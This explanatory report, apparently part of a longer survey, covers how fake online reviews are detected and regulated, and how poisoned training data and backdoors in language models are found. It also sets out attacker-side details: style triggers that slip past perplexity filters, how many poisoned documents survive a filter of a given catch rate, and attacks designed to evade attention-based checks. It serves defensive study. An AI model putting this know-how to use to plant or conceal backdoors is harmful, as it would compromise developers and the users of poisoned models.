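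*Account and network behaviour* covers evidence other than the text, such as when an account posts, whether it bought the product, and which other accounts review the same businesses. Yao and colleagues note that hired reviewers tend to post in bursts, which makes their campaigns easier to detect. Companies also pool this evidence. According to Amazon's *The Coalition for Trusted Reviews brings industry leaders together*, coalition members including Booking.com and Expedia share intelligence about networks of bad actors.

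| Evidence | What it needs | Where it fails on short reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | Many labelled examples resembling the text to be judged | A few words contain few of the features it has learned |
| Likelihood-based test | A language model similar to the generator | Genuine stock phrases such as "great product" are also very predictable |
| Watermark | A cooperating developer, and a detector with the key | There are too few words for the pattern to stand out |
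| Account behaviour | Private platform data | It doesn't depend on length, but a new account has little history |

Length matters for the first three because they add up weak evidence from each word. Suppose each word shifts a detector's score by 0.1 in the right direction on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the words are independent. After *n* words, the total shift averages 0.1*n*, with a standard deviation of √*n*. The detector would be wrong about 42% of the time after 4 words, 29% after 30 and 4% after 300. In a sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* found an average length of 30 words, and a tenth of the reviews had fewer than four.

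The same arithmetic makes watermarks hard to detect reliably in short reviews. If the generator picks a favoured word 70% of the time instead of 50%, a 30-word review will typically contain 21 of them. About 2% of human reviews of that length would contain at least as many by chance, which is too many false positives for a large site. In a 200-word review, the same rate would give 140 favoured words, and the chance of a human review containing that many is below one in ten million. Watermark detection also can't identify text from a generator whose developer didn't add a watermark, and the watermark would also appear in a genuine complaint that a customer had used the generator to polish.

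Likelihood-based tests and watermarks can't catch a fake review written by a person, because they detect only machine-written text. A classifier trained on labelled fakes might catch it from the wording, and account evidence might catch it however well it is written. But account evidence can miss fakes when software posts them at a steady pace instead of in telltale bursts. A check for verified purchases stops people who never bought the product, but not a reviewer who buys it through the shop and whom the seller then reimburses.

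### Detectors from 2017 and 2019

Yao and colleagues trained a neural network on 617,000 five-star Yelp reviews to predict text one character at a time, then used it to write restaurant reviews. They tested a classifier on these reviews that used 77 linguistic features, such as sentence length and the share of positive words. At the setting that suited the attacker best, the classifier caught 58% of the machine-written reviews, but only 18% of the reviews it flagged were machine-written. Flagging reviews at random would have been right 12% of the time, the share of test reviews that were machine-written. At the setting where crowdworkers did worst, they caught 16% of the machine-written reviews, and 41% of their flags were correct. They rated the machine-written reviews they missed almost as useful as genuine ones (3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.28).

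The defence that Yao and colleagues proposed compares character distributions. The defender trains one model, *F*, on machine-written reviews and another, *L*, on genuine ones, then runs a new review through both. For a review with characters *x₁* to *x_N*, the score is the average over all positions of

*log [ P_F(next character | earlier characters) / P_L(next character | earlier characters) ]*

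A positive score means *F* predicted the review better, so the defender flags it. The idea was that a generator of limited size can't store everything about the reviews it learned from, so its sentences may look natural but still contain small errors in how often one character follows another.

They reported results as an *F1 score*, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged reviews that are machine-written) and *recall* (the share of machine-written reviews that get flagged):

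*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

The defence reached 0.98 when trained on 120,000 machine-written reviews, compared with 0.55 for the linguistic classifier. It reached 0.80 when trained on 1,000. Requiring at least 300 characters per review raised that to 0.86, but the rule would exclude most reviews on a site like Amazon. Three hundred characters is roughly 55 words, and only a tenth of the Amazon reviews in the sample above had more than 60.

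Yao and colleagues expected this defence to hold because a generator that was better at evading it would take much longer to train. Doubling the generator from 1,024 to 2,048 units reduced detection by only 2.7% but increased the attacker's training time by 435%. They assumed attackers would train their own models from scratch, but two years later attackers could download the pretrained GPT-2.

In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) finetuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on Amazon and Yelp reviews. They showed 80 volunteers one genuine review beside three machine-written ones and asked which was genuine. The volunteers were right between 20.8% and 34.6% of the time, depending on the generator and the site, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

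Software did better. Adelani and colleagues measured the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of machine-written reviews a detector misses equals the share of genuine reviews it wrongly flags. It was 40.7% for Grover, a detector built for fake news, 38.5% for GLTR and 23.5% for OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. Combining GLTR with OpenAI's detector lowered the rate to 22.5%. The test used only 80 genuine and 160 machine-written reviews from each site, so small differences between detectors are not reliable. An error rate above 20% is far too high to remove reviews automatically. The detector that Chiang and colleagues later tried on ARG's reviews had a similar problem, flagging nearly a third of the genuine ones.

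### Why current results range from 50% to 99.98%

*Hidden Persuaders* tested people on more recent text, using 25 Amazon reviews and 25 more written by ChatGPT o1, which was instructed to imitate the length, tone and spelling mistakes of real ones. The 288 British adults who judged all 50 reviews were 50.8% accurate on average. They called 35.8% of the machine-written reviews fake, but also 34.2% of the human ones, so a "fake" judgment would give a moderator almost no information about whether a machine wrote the review. More confident participants were not more accurate.

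Seven language models did no better, with accuracies between about 35% and 50%. Most of them labelled nearly every review as real. Grok-3 labelled all of them as real, which guarantees a score of 50% when half of the reviews are real. ChatGPT o1 recognised its own reviews in only 1 of 75 attempts.

People and models made different mistakes. People distrusted enthusiastic five-star reviews, whoever wrote them, and tended to believe negative fakes, which is worrying for a business whose rival posts false complaints. The models tended to classify long, detailed reviews as genuine, and a generator can easily write long reviews.

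In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) generated 78,000 reviews of Google services and businesses with six language models, using 50 prompts, 117 tones and several rounds of rewriting. They finetuned RoBERTa, a small language model, as a detector, and it reached an F1 score of 99.98% on held-out reviews of the same kind. Its performance dropped on Reddit posts, news and film reviews from the RAID benchmark.

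The results are compatible because RoBERTa learned from a large labelled collection, while the people and chatbots in *Hidden Persuaders* saw no labelled examples and got no feedback. A trained classifier can pick up differences that readers miss, as BERT did with BGMAttack's rewritten reviews. Even the 50 reviews in *Hidden Persuaders* may have contained such differences. The machine-written ones averaged 66 words and the human ones 36, although the gap wasn't statistically significant in such a small sample.

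The other difference is that RoBERTa got its near-perfect score on reviews produced by the same models and prompts as its training data, whereas a shop doesn't know which model a fraudster uses. Yao and colleagues' linguistic classifier quickly lost accuracy when they changed only the generator's *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely characters. Their own defence performed better, provided it was trained on text generated at a higher temperature than the text it was classifying.

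Neither result measures how well anyone can spot a deceptive review. In *Hidden Persuaders*, "fake" means machine-written, and the researchers couldn't know whether a seller had paid for some of the 25 "real" reviews. The study also used only one generator and one set of instructions, so it shows that convincing machine-written reviews are easy to produce, but it doesn't show that all machine-written reviews are convincing.

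As Yao and colleagues acknowledged, attackers can adapt a generator to whatever detectors measure, so a detector's accuracy on past fakes may not hold for future ones.

Independent tests of commercial detectors on product reviews appear to be scarce, so a shop considering one should run its own test. Reviews from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are a good source of human writing, even if some are fake. If a detector flags none of 300 such reviews, the shop can be about 95% confident that its false positive rate on similar text is below 1%. The shop should also test recent reviews that honest customers polished with a chatbot, since these are the genuine reviews a text detector is most likely to flag.

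### What platforms remove

Trustpilot, a large review site, removed 7.8 million reviews as fake in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million submitted, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports that automated systems made 91% of the removals and that more than 200 specialists handle complex cases.

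Trustpilot removed 4.5 million reviews in 2024. According to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*, 61 million reviews were posted that year, so the share removed rose from about 7% in 2024 to 11%, if the two totals are comparable. The increase may reflect more fraud or better detection. Trustpilot credited better systems for an earlier 53% increase in automatic removals, from 2023 to 2024, according to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*.

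A removal is the platform's verdict, and nobody outside can easily check it. The total includes genuine reviews removed by mistake and leaves out every fake that got through. Two invented cases show how little 7.8 million removals reveal about the number of fakes:

- If 90% of the removed reviews were fake, and the removals caught half of all fakes, people submitted about 14 million fakes. That is 20% of submissions, and 7 million of them are still online.
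- If only 60% of the removed reviews were fake, but the removals caught 90% of all fakes, people submitted about 5.2 million. That is 7% of submissions, and Trustpilot deleted 3.1 million honest reviews.

Platforms are also hard to compare. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study of 2.7 million Google Maps reviews. The 1.95% is much lower than Trustpilot's 11%, but it covers only reviews that were published and then disappeared within a week. Google says it scans every review before publication, so the figure excludes any it blocks at that stage. Customers may also have deleted some of the missing reviews themselves.

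In the older Yelp data that Yao and colleagues used, the site's filter had hidden 12% of about 2.1 million restaurant reviews, with shares from 10% to 22% across the five collections in the data. Yelp acknowledged that the filter was imperfect. *Hidden Persuaders* cites a 2023 estimate by Britain's Department for Business and Trade that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. These figures are similar but do not confirm each other, because the first counts a filter's decisions and the second estimates how many fakes remain.

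Planting known fakes gives better evidence about what a platform misses. In *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, the British consumer group Which? describes setting up a fake business on Google and buying reviews for it, which appeared despite Google's scanning. A few planted reviews can show that a filter misses fakes, but not how often. A platform could estimate that rate by planting several hundred varied fakes, without telling its moderators which ones they were, and recording how many survived.

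Fake reviews that escape detection may now reach people who never visit the review site, because AI-generated answers cite such sites. Business Quarter describes a study, commissioned by Trustpilot, of 804,491 AI-generated answers about 1,926 brands. The answers cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as the next most cited review site.

### How many flagged reviews would be fake?

A moderator deciding whether to delete a flagged review needs to know the detector's precision, which depends on how common fakes are. If *p* is the share of reviews that are fake, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

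*precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))*

For illustration, assume that exactly 7.8 million of Trustpilot's 70 million submissions were fake and the rest genuine. A detector that caught 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine reviews would flag 7.02 million fakes and 622,000 genuine reviews, a precision of 92%. The table repeats the calculation for weaker detectors and for a site where only 2% of reviews are fake. The last row uses the best equal error rate from 2019 and generously assumes that every fake is machine-written and no genuine review is.

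| Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 11% are fake | Precision if 2% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 92% | 65% |
| 90% | 5% | 69% | 27% |
| 77.5% | 22.5% | 30% | 7% |

In the second row, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% causes the detector to flag almost 2.5 million more genuine reviews. In the last row, the detector would flag 14 million genuine reviews. Tests on equal numbers of real and machine-written reviews, such as the one behind Yao and colleagues' score of 0.98, do not show this problem because genuine reviews make up a much smaller share of the test set than of the reviews on a real site.

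Combining text with account behaviour helps a great deal. Suppose half of all fakes, but only 1% of genuine reviews, come from accounts that post in suspicious bursts. If this signal is independent of the text detector in the second row, 99% of the reviews that trigger both on the 11% site would be fake. Only 45% of the fakes would trigger both, so a platform might reasonably delete reviews that do so automatically and send the other flagged reviews to a person. That person would need access to the account data, since people who judged the text alone did no better than chance.

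### The law on fake reviews

Laws on fake reviews mostly ignore the question of who or what wrote the text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a rule in August 2024 that took effect on 21 October that year. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) summarises the six practices it bans:

- writing, buying, selling or spreading reviews that materially misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience, including AI-generated ones;
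- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative;
- posting reviews by managers or employees without clearly disclosing the connection;
- presenting a review site as independent when the business controls it;
- suppressing negative reviews through baseless legal threats, intimidation or false accusations, or hiding them while claiming to show every review;
- buying or selling fake signs of popularity on social media, such as followers generated by bots.

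This rule allows the polished toaster complaint but prohibits the handwritten fake review. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, so a merchant with 20 fake reviews could owe more than $1 million if each counted as one violation.

Enforcement began slowly. The FTC's first public enforcement action under the rule came on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. A letter is not a formal finding that a company broke the rule. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Companies* quotes examples of the conduct at issue, such as paying employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family. These examples involve people, and investigators would be more likely to prove them with payment records than with a text detector.

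The same day, the FTC withdrew an earlier settlement order against an AI company. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) reports that the agency no longer considered the company responsible for any fake or false reviews. The decision suggests that the agency is more interested in businesses that use fake reviews than in those that supply writing tools, though one case is weak evidence of a general policy.

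Two larger cases followed in late 2026. In October, a federal court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics, which offered help to sextortion victims. The FTC's allegations include "deceptive review practices", according to *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026). In November, the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million over claims that it had misled customers about shipping times, product reviews and the origin of its cotton. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that the order would bar Shein from suppressing negative reviews and that the company admitted no liability. The settlement was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Hooke (2026), in *Shopped at Shein?*. The payment covers several kinds of alleged deception, so it doesn't show what fake reviews alone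 would cost a company.

Since April 2025, British law has also required businesses that publish reviews to take "reasonable and proportionate" steps to prevent and remove fake ones, as Business Quarter explains. In March 2026, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million after investigating whether its reviews were authentic and representative. Trustpilot disputed the findings and said it would appeal. Such pressure gives platforms a reason to remove more reviews. If they do so by lowering the threshold of a text detector, honest customers who write with a chatbot will be the first to lose their reviews.

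## Detecting poisoned examples in a training set

A developer who scrapes a review site for training data also collects the fake reviews that the site's moderators missed. The developer cares less about whether a machine wrote a review than whether training on it would plant a backdoor. The developer has two advantages over the moderators. They can compare each example with the whole dataset, and they can train a model on the suspect data and study its behavior on each example. Every detection method relies on some property that poisoned examples tend to share, so an attacker can evade a method if they can create poisoned examples without that property.

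### Odd words

An out-of-place word makes a sentence harder to predict, so deleting the word lowers the sentence's perplexity. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, turned this into a suspicion score for each word:

*f(i) = p₀ − p(i)*

Here *p₀* is the perplexity of the whole text and *p(i)* is its perplexity without the *i*th word. ONION uses GPT-2 to calculate each word's score and removes the words that score above a threshold. Qi and colleagues designed it to clean the inputs to a trained model, but a defender can also run it over a training set. A variant in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) treats a large change in perplexity as a sign that the whole text is poisoned.

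Suppose an attacker hides a trigger in two versions of a toaster complaint, and the defender sets the perplexity threshold at 50. The perplexities are invented.

| Poisoned complaint | Perplexity | Lowest perplexity after deleting one word | Highest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The toaster is slow and its walrus lever sticks. | 210 | 80 (without "walrus") | 130 | ONION deletes "walrus" |
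| The toaster takes a long time to heat up, and the lever tends to get stuck. | 30 | 26 (without "long") | 4 | The text passes unchanged |

Measurements on real text show the same contrast. You et al. found that inserting an odd word into film reviews raised their perplexity by 488 on average, whereas having GPT-3.5 rewrite them in no particular style lowered it by 363. A filter that discards high-perplexity text would therefore remove clean reviews before the rewritten ones.

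In tests on film reviews with an odd-word trigger, ONION deleted 76% of the trigger words, but only 56% of the words it deleted from poisoned texts were triggers. It also deleted at least one word from 29% of clean texts. When Qi and colleagues used ONION to clean training data for BERT, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 13%. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, the rate fell only to 97%. *RAP* (2021), which presents a rival defence, explains that a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity of the text around it. ONION may delete a word or two of the sentence, but the remaining words still work as a trigger.

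The score is reliable only if the language model fits the kind of text being checked. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) replaced GPT-2 with a model trained on source code, since a model of English assigns low probability to ordinary code. Languages other than English raise the same problem.

### A perplexity filter for Hindi

In *BhashaGuard*, Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter on Hindi film reviews, toxic comments and other short texts. One of their attacks, HinToken, inserts an uncommon Hindi word, and the other, HinSent, appends a short everyday sentence. For both, they aimed to poison 10% of the training data and gave the poisoned texts the wrong label.

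The filter scores whole texts instead of single words. The defender calculates the perplexity of texts known to be clean, sets a threshold at the 95th percentile, and discards every training text whose perplexity exceeds it. The table gives the attack success rate for each language model used to calculate perplexity, averaged over three datasets and three victim models.

| Attack | No defence | GPT-2 | Gemma 2B | LLaMA 2 |
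|---|---|---|---|---|
| HinToken | 53.1% | 31.4% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| HinSent | 62.3% | 41.6% | 36.5% | 26.3% |

On average, the filter cut the attacks' success by a little under half. This is surprisingly good, because the attacks accepted only insertions that raised perplexity by at most 2.5, and the average rise was about 1. If the perplexity of clean Hindi texts varies much more than that, few poisoned texts should cross the filter's threshold. Layek and colleagues don't report what share of the poisoned texts the filter caught, or how much the attacks' success falls when the same number of texts is removed at random, so it is unclear why success fell so far. Several results for different models or attacks are also identical to four decimal places, which may be a copying error.

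At this threshold, the filter discards about 5% of unpoisoned text if the training data resembles the clean sample. The filter also requires that sample, which may be hard to get in a language with few trustworthy datasets.

### Words tied to one label

Defenses based on word-label statistics flag words that predict a label suspiciously well, regardless of how fluent the text is. They usually score words with the z-score that BITE's attacker tries to raise. This score increases as a word becomes more common and more closely tied to one label.

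Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and "cloudy" appears in 100 poisoned reviews, all labelled positive, and 20 honest ones, half of them positive. Then 110 of the 120 reviews containing "cloudy" are labelled positive, which gives the word a z-score of 9.1. DeBITE deletes words that score above 3 from the training data, so it would delete "cloudy".

Words that no attacker planted can score even higher. If "terrible" occurs in 200 reviews and 180 of them are negative, its score for the negative label is 11.3. DeBITE would delete it, although a sentiment classifier should learn what it means. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell by only about one percentage point, presumably because BERT can judge most reviews from the words that remain.

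A defender can reduce such mistakes by checking how each suspicious word affects the model's predictions. *WeDef* (2022) describes BFClass, a method that removes the word from a text and compares the poisoned model's predictions before and after. A long complaint usually still reads as a complaint without the word "terrible". If deleting "cloudy" changes the prediction for a complaint from positive to negative, the word was probably a trigger. An older method, BKI, looks for frequent words that strongly affect the model's predictions and discards every example that contains them.

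These methods work best when the trigger is one word or a few. When the trigger is a style, its influence is spread over many words, and each gets a modest score. When Gupta and colleagues poisoned 5% of the film reviews with correctly labelled biblical text, DeBITE lowered the attack success rate only from 31.5% to 27.9%.

### Examples that stand apart inside the model

Before a classifier chooses a label, its later layers turn the text into a list of numbers, called a *representation*. A trigger is a strong clue to the label, so training tends to amplify its effect on these numbers. The representations of poisoned examples may then be separate from those of clean examples with the same label, even if no single word identifies the poisoned ones.

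Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find poisoned images. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and collects the representations of all examples with one label. After subtracting their average, the defender finds the direction *v* in which they vary most. Each example's outlier score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction:

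*τ(i) = ((h(i) − h̄) · v)²*

where *h(i)* is the example's representation and *h̄* is the average. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, repeats this for every label, and trains a new model on the rest.

Tran and colleagues planted backdoors with as few as 250 poisoned images in a dataset with 5,000 images per label. After they removed suspected images and retrained the model, triggered images fooled it at a rate within 1% of the rate for a cleanly trained model. But the method needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and it removes one and a half times that number from each label. With a limit of 250 and ten labels, it removes 3,750 images, of which at most 250 are poisoned. The defender therefore loses at least 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the dataset.

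The mathematical guarantee also weakens as poison becomes rarer. It holds if

*‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε*

where *μ₁* and *μ₂* are the average clean and poisoned representations, *σ²* is a limit on the variance within each group, and *ε* is the poisoned share. At 5% poison, the two averages must be 11 standard deviations apart; at 1%, the distance is 24. The method can succeed without meeting this condition, but the formula shows why a few examples are hard to find this way.

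*Activation clustering* uses the same kind of representations but sorts those for each label into two groups. It chooses the groups to minimise

*Σ ‖h(i) − c(i)‖²*

where *c(i)* is the centre of the group containing example *i*. If one group is unusually small or far from the other, the defender treats it as poison. Two groups always exist mathematically, however, so a clean label may simply split into short and long reviews.

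*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2022) introduced CUBE, a clustering method for text that doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance. CUBE trains a model on the suspect data, compresses the model's representation of each example to ten numbers, and looks for dense clusters. For each label, it keeps only the largest cluster, because the defender expects poison to be rarer than clean text. It could therefore also discard a group of clean but unusual reviews, such as those in a regional dialect.

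A common check on such clusters is the *silhouette score*, *(b − a) / max(a, b)*, where *a* is an example's average distance from the others in its cluster and *b* is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the clusters are well separated, and a negative score means the example is closer to another cluster than to its own.

### Tests on style triggers

Cui and colleagues compared several defences on film reviews, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Some poisoned texts had the wrong label and others already had the target label. The table gives the attack success rate after the defender filtered the data and trained BERT on what remained. The last column shows the result of removing all the poisoned texts and nothing else.

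| Trigger | No defence | ONION | BKI | CUBE | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd word | 100% | 29.9% | 15.8% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 49.8% | 33.6% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence structure | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.5% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Biblical style | 77.3% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

Only CUBE clearly worked against the last two triggers. Its result for biblical style is lower than the perfect filter's, but the difference is probably noise. The perfect filter's 29.0% shows that many of the attack's successes do not depend on a backdoor, since a clean model misclassifies the same rewritten texts.

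CUBE did much worse when every poisoned text had a correct label. Gupta and colleagues found that it had no effect on three such attacks, including one that used a biblical style. They suggest that poisoned texts stand out only when mislabelled. For example, a complaint in biblical style labelled "positive" differs in content from the other positive reviews, while praise in the same style does not.

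The results from You and colleagues complicate this explanation. They also tried ONION and CUBE against LLMBkd, their correctly labelled attack, at a poison rate of 1%:

| Data | Poisoned texts | Biblical: no defence | ONION | CUBE | Plain rewriting: no defence | ONION | CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 69 | 96.7% | 97.6% | 55.5% | 39.7% | 21.8% | 33.8% |
| Offensive tweets | 58 | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.4% | 84.3% | 88.7% |
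| Hate speech | 72 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 50.3% | 41.9% | 46.2% |
| News | 1,080 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 17.6% | 96.1% | 96.7% | 45.2% |

CUBE worked on the news data even though the labels were correct. That dataset is much larger, so a 1% poison rate meant 1,080 poisoned texts, perhaps enough to form their own cluster. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) gives this idea some support. When 0.3% of the film reviews were poisoned (about 21 texts), CUBE lowered the success rate of a GPT-written style attack only from 85.1% to 82.3%, even though the labels were wrong. But CUBE found none of the roughly 346 poisoned texts that Gupta and colleagues used, so the number of poisoned texts can't be the whole explanation.

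A defender comparing filters by attack success rates after retraining should also measure how many clean examples each filter removes, because a filter can look effective simply by discarding much of the data.

### Filters for instruction data

CUBE is harder to use on instruction data, which usually has no small set of labels by which to group the examples. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) tested it on question-answering data for Vicuna-7B, a chatbot model. On one dataset, CUBE's silhouette scores were negative, and it misclassified many clean examples as poisoned. The paper's method, GraCeFul, clusters examples by their gradients and separated clean and poisoned examples more clearly.

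Removing odd words remains a poor defence against triggers based on writing style. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), an attack triggered by emotional style still succeeded at least 98% of the time on news text after ONION had removed odd words. The success rate of another attack, which scatters several trigger words through the text, fell to between 26% and 50%, depending on the model.

A defender can also use a language model to judge each example. The model can flag an answer that promotes a brand for no reason, which perplexity can't measure. This works less well when the promotion suits the question. For example, GPT-4 flagged few of AutoBackdoor's prompts about quick meals. A model that judges one example at a time also can't detect that 200 answers all recommend the same restaurant, although counting brand names could reveal this.

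### Tracing a bad output to its source

*Influence estimation* starts from something the model did wrong. If a user reports that a chatbot recommended a strange product, the developer can look for the training examples that made this answer more likely. One common estimate is

*influence(z) = Σ η(t) g(t, bad) · g(t, z)*

The sum runs over saved copies of the model from different points in training. For each copy *t*, *g(t, bad)* is the gradient for the bad output, *g(t, z)* is the gradient for the training example *z*, and *η(t)* is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on *z* pushed the model towards the bad output. The developer ranks all the examples by this sum and reads those at the top.

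The ranking can miss poison that the model has learned thoroughly. You et al. note that examples a model finds easy have small gradients and so little influence. Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient for the bad output is (2, 1). A well-learned poisoned example with gradient (0.03, 0.01) scores 0.07, while an innocent but difficult example with gradient (2, −1) scores 3. Dividing each score by the lengths of the two gradients corrects the order, giving 0.99 for the poisoned example and 0.60 for the innocent one. Using copies of the model saved early in training also helps, because the model had not yet learned the poison.

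A more basic limit is that the developer needs a bad output to trace. Tran and colleagues point out that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors, which cause no errors on typical test examples. The method therefore suits an investigation after an attack better than a routine check. It also takes a lot of computing, because for each saved copy of the model, the developer must calculate a gradient for every training example, which takes at least as much computing as another pass through the data.

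### 250 documents among 100 million

When poisoned documents are rare, even an accurate filter is hard to use. Suppose a pretraining set contains 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. That number was enough to plant a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would flag about a million clean documents. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned ones, only about one in 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. Reading every flagged document at one minute each would take more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person.

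The developer could discard every flagged document without reading it. Losing 1% of the data might be acceptable, but a perplexity filter would remove a disproportionately large share of poetry, dialect and text in languages its model was barely trained on.

Discarding also helps only if the filter catches most of the poison. A filter that catches 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, a number that failed in the same experiments. But an attacker who expects this can insert 625 documents, so that 250 survive. In general, a filter that catches a share *r* of the poison multiplies the number of documents the attacker must insert by *1/(1 − r)*. If the filter catches 90%, the attacker needs 2,500 documents, which a generator can easily write. GPT-4 flagged at most 8% of AutoBackdoor's prompts, and against a filter with that catch rate the attacker would need only 272 documents.

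The cost of computing is a smaller obstacle. If each document has 1,000 tokens and a language-model judge costs 10 cents per million tokens, judging the whole set costs $10,000. Combining two filters would help more than making one cheaper. If each filter had a 1% false positive rate and their mistakes were independent, only about 10,000 clean documents would trigger both, which one person could read in a month. But if each caught 90% of the poison, only 81% of it would trigger both.

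The spectral method is even less suited to this scale. With 250 poisoned documents in 100 million, its guarantee holds only if the two averages are about 1,500 standard deviations apart. Finetuning data is much easier to check. A 1% false positive rate on 10,000 examples produces 100 false alarms, which a person could read in under two hours.

Some poisoned documents would be easy to catch at any scale. Those used by Souly and colleagues contained hundreds of random tokens, which any perplexity filter should flag. The fluent technical notes that Hu and colleagues used to plant a command would probably pass such a filter.

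### Measures that need no detection

A developer can also make poisoning harder without deciding which documents are poisoned.

| Measure | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records, which state where each document came from and when | Keeping the records through every stage of processing | An attacker edits a source that the developer trusts |
| File hashes, which reveal later changes | Discarding files that changed for innocent reasons | The poison was there when someone recorded the hash |
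| Deduplication, which removes repeated text | Losing some legitimate repetition, and the computing needed to find near-copies | A generator words each document differently |
| Limits on documents per source | Losing good text from large sites | The attacker uses many sites or accounts |
| Retraining on trusted data | Another training run, and the work of checking the data | The trusted dataset is too small, or does not correct the behaviour |

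Provenance records make influence estimation much more useful. If tracing leads to one poisoned document, the developer can use the records to find other documents from the same website or contributor and remove them all, including those with low influence scores. An attacker can weaken this response by spreading the poison across sources with no visible connection.

Limiting the number of documents from each source raises an attacker's costs only slightly when domains are cheap. With a limit of ten documents per domain, someone who wants to insert 250 needs 25 domains, which would cost $250 at $10 each. The same limit would remove nearly all of Wikipedia, so a developer would have to exempt large trusted sites, and an attacker could target those instead. Limits are more useful for instruction datasets, where a maintainer can require contributors to prove who they are.

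Finetuning a poisoned model on trusted data can remove a backdoor even if nobody has found the poisoned examples, but the amount of data matters. Cui and colleagues took six attacks on BERT that succeeded at least 90% of the time on SST-2's short film reviews. They then finetuned the poisoned models on clean reviews from IMDb, a dataset with about 39 times as many words. Afterward, three of the attacks succeeded between 11% and 20% of the time, but the others still succeeded 61%, 77% and 93% of the time. When they planted the backdoors with IMDb reviews and finetuned on SST-2, every attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time.

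Cui and colleagues note that some of the remaining success may be due to rewritten texts whose meaning had changed. The attackers in these experiments also controlled the original training, so an outsider's backdoor might be easier to remove. Training a model from scratch on trusted data alone would avoid the backdoor. A company could pay people to write and check a few thousand reviews for a sentiment classifier, but nobody can check 100 million pretraining documents this way.

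## Detecting a backdoor in a trained model

A company that downloads a finished model usually has no training set to filter, so it has to examine the model itself. It may want to know whether the model has a backdoor, what the trigger is, or whether a particular input contains the trigger, and these questions call for different methods. The company can reject a model that shows signs of tampering without finding the trigger. Checking individual inputs can protect a model already in use, but it can't reveal the backdoor until someone sends the trigger.

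### Searching for a trigger

One approach is to search for a string that forces a suspicious output. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, describe this search for classifiers as minimising

*L(t) = average of −log p(target label | x + t)*

where *t* is the candidate trigger and the average covers clean texts *x* that have a different label. If one short string makes nearly every complaint come out as positive, the classifier probably has a backdoor. The defender repeats the search for every label, using gradients to adjust the numerical representations of words and then looking for real words nearby. This takes access to the weights and some clean labelled texts, but no clean model.

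The search is much harder for a model that writes text, because the defender can't list every possible target behaviour. The number of possible triggers is also huge, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings.

A trigger can also be a circumstance, such as the current year, instead of a particular string. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers of this kind by working backwards from a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

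### Attention and output scores

Language models use *attention* to determine how much each token draws on the others. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that triggers distort attention in backdoored classifiers. In one film review, part of the model that normally focused on "brilliant" focused on the trigger word instead. Lyu's detector, AttenTD, tests candidate triggers for this shift. It needs the model's attention values and some ordinary texts.

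Lyu's other detector, TABDet, uses the final scores that a classifier gives each label. When the defender adds many candidate triggers to ordinary texts, a backdoored classifier gives the correct label unusually low scores for some of the triggers. TABDet summarises the lowest scores in a standard format, so one detector can cover several language tasks. But the defender must first train that detector on models known to be clean or backdoored.

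An attacker who controls training can prepare for such checks. Lyu also designed an attack that trains selected parts of a model to focus on the trigger. This made the backdoor more effective, but average attention measurements did not clearly distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

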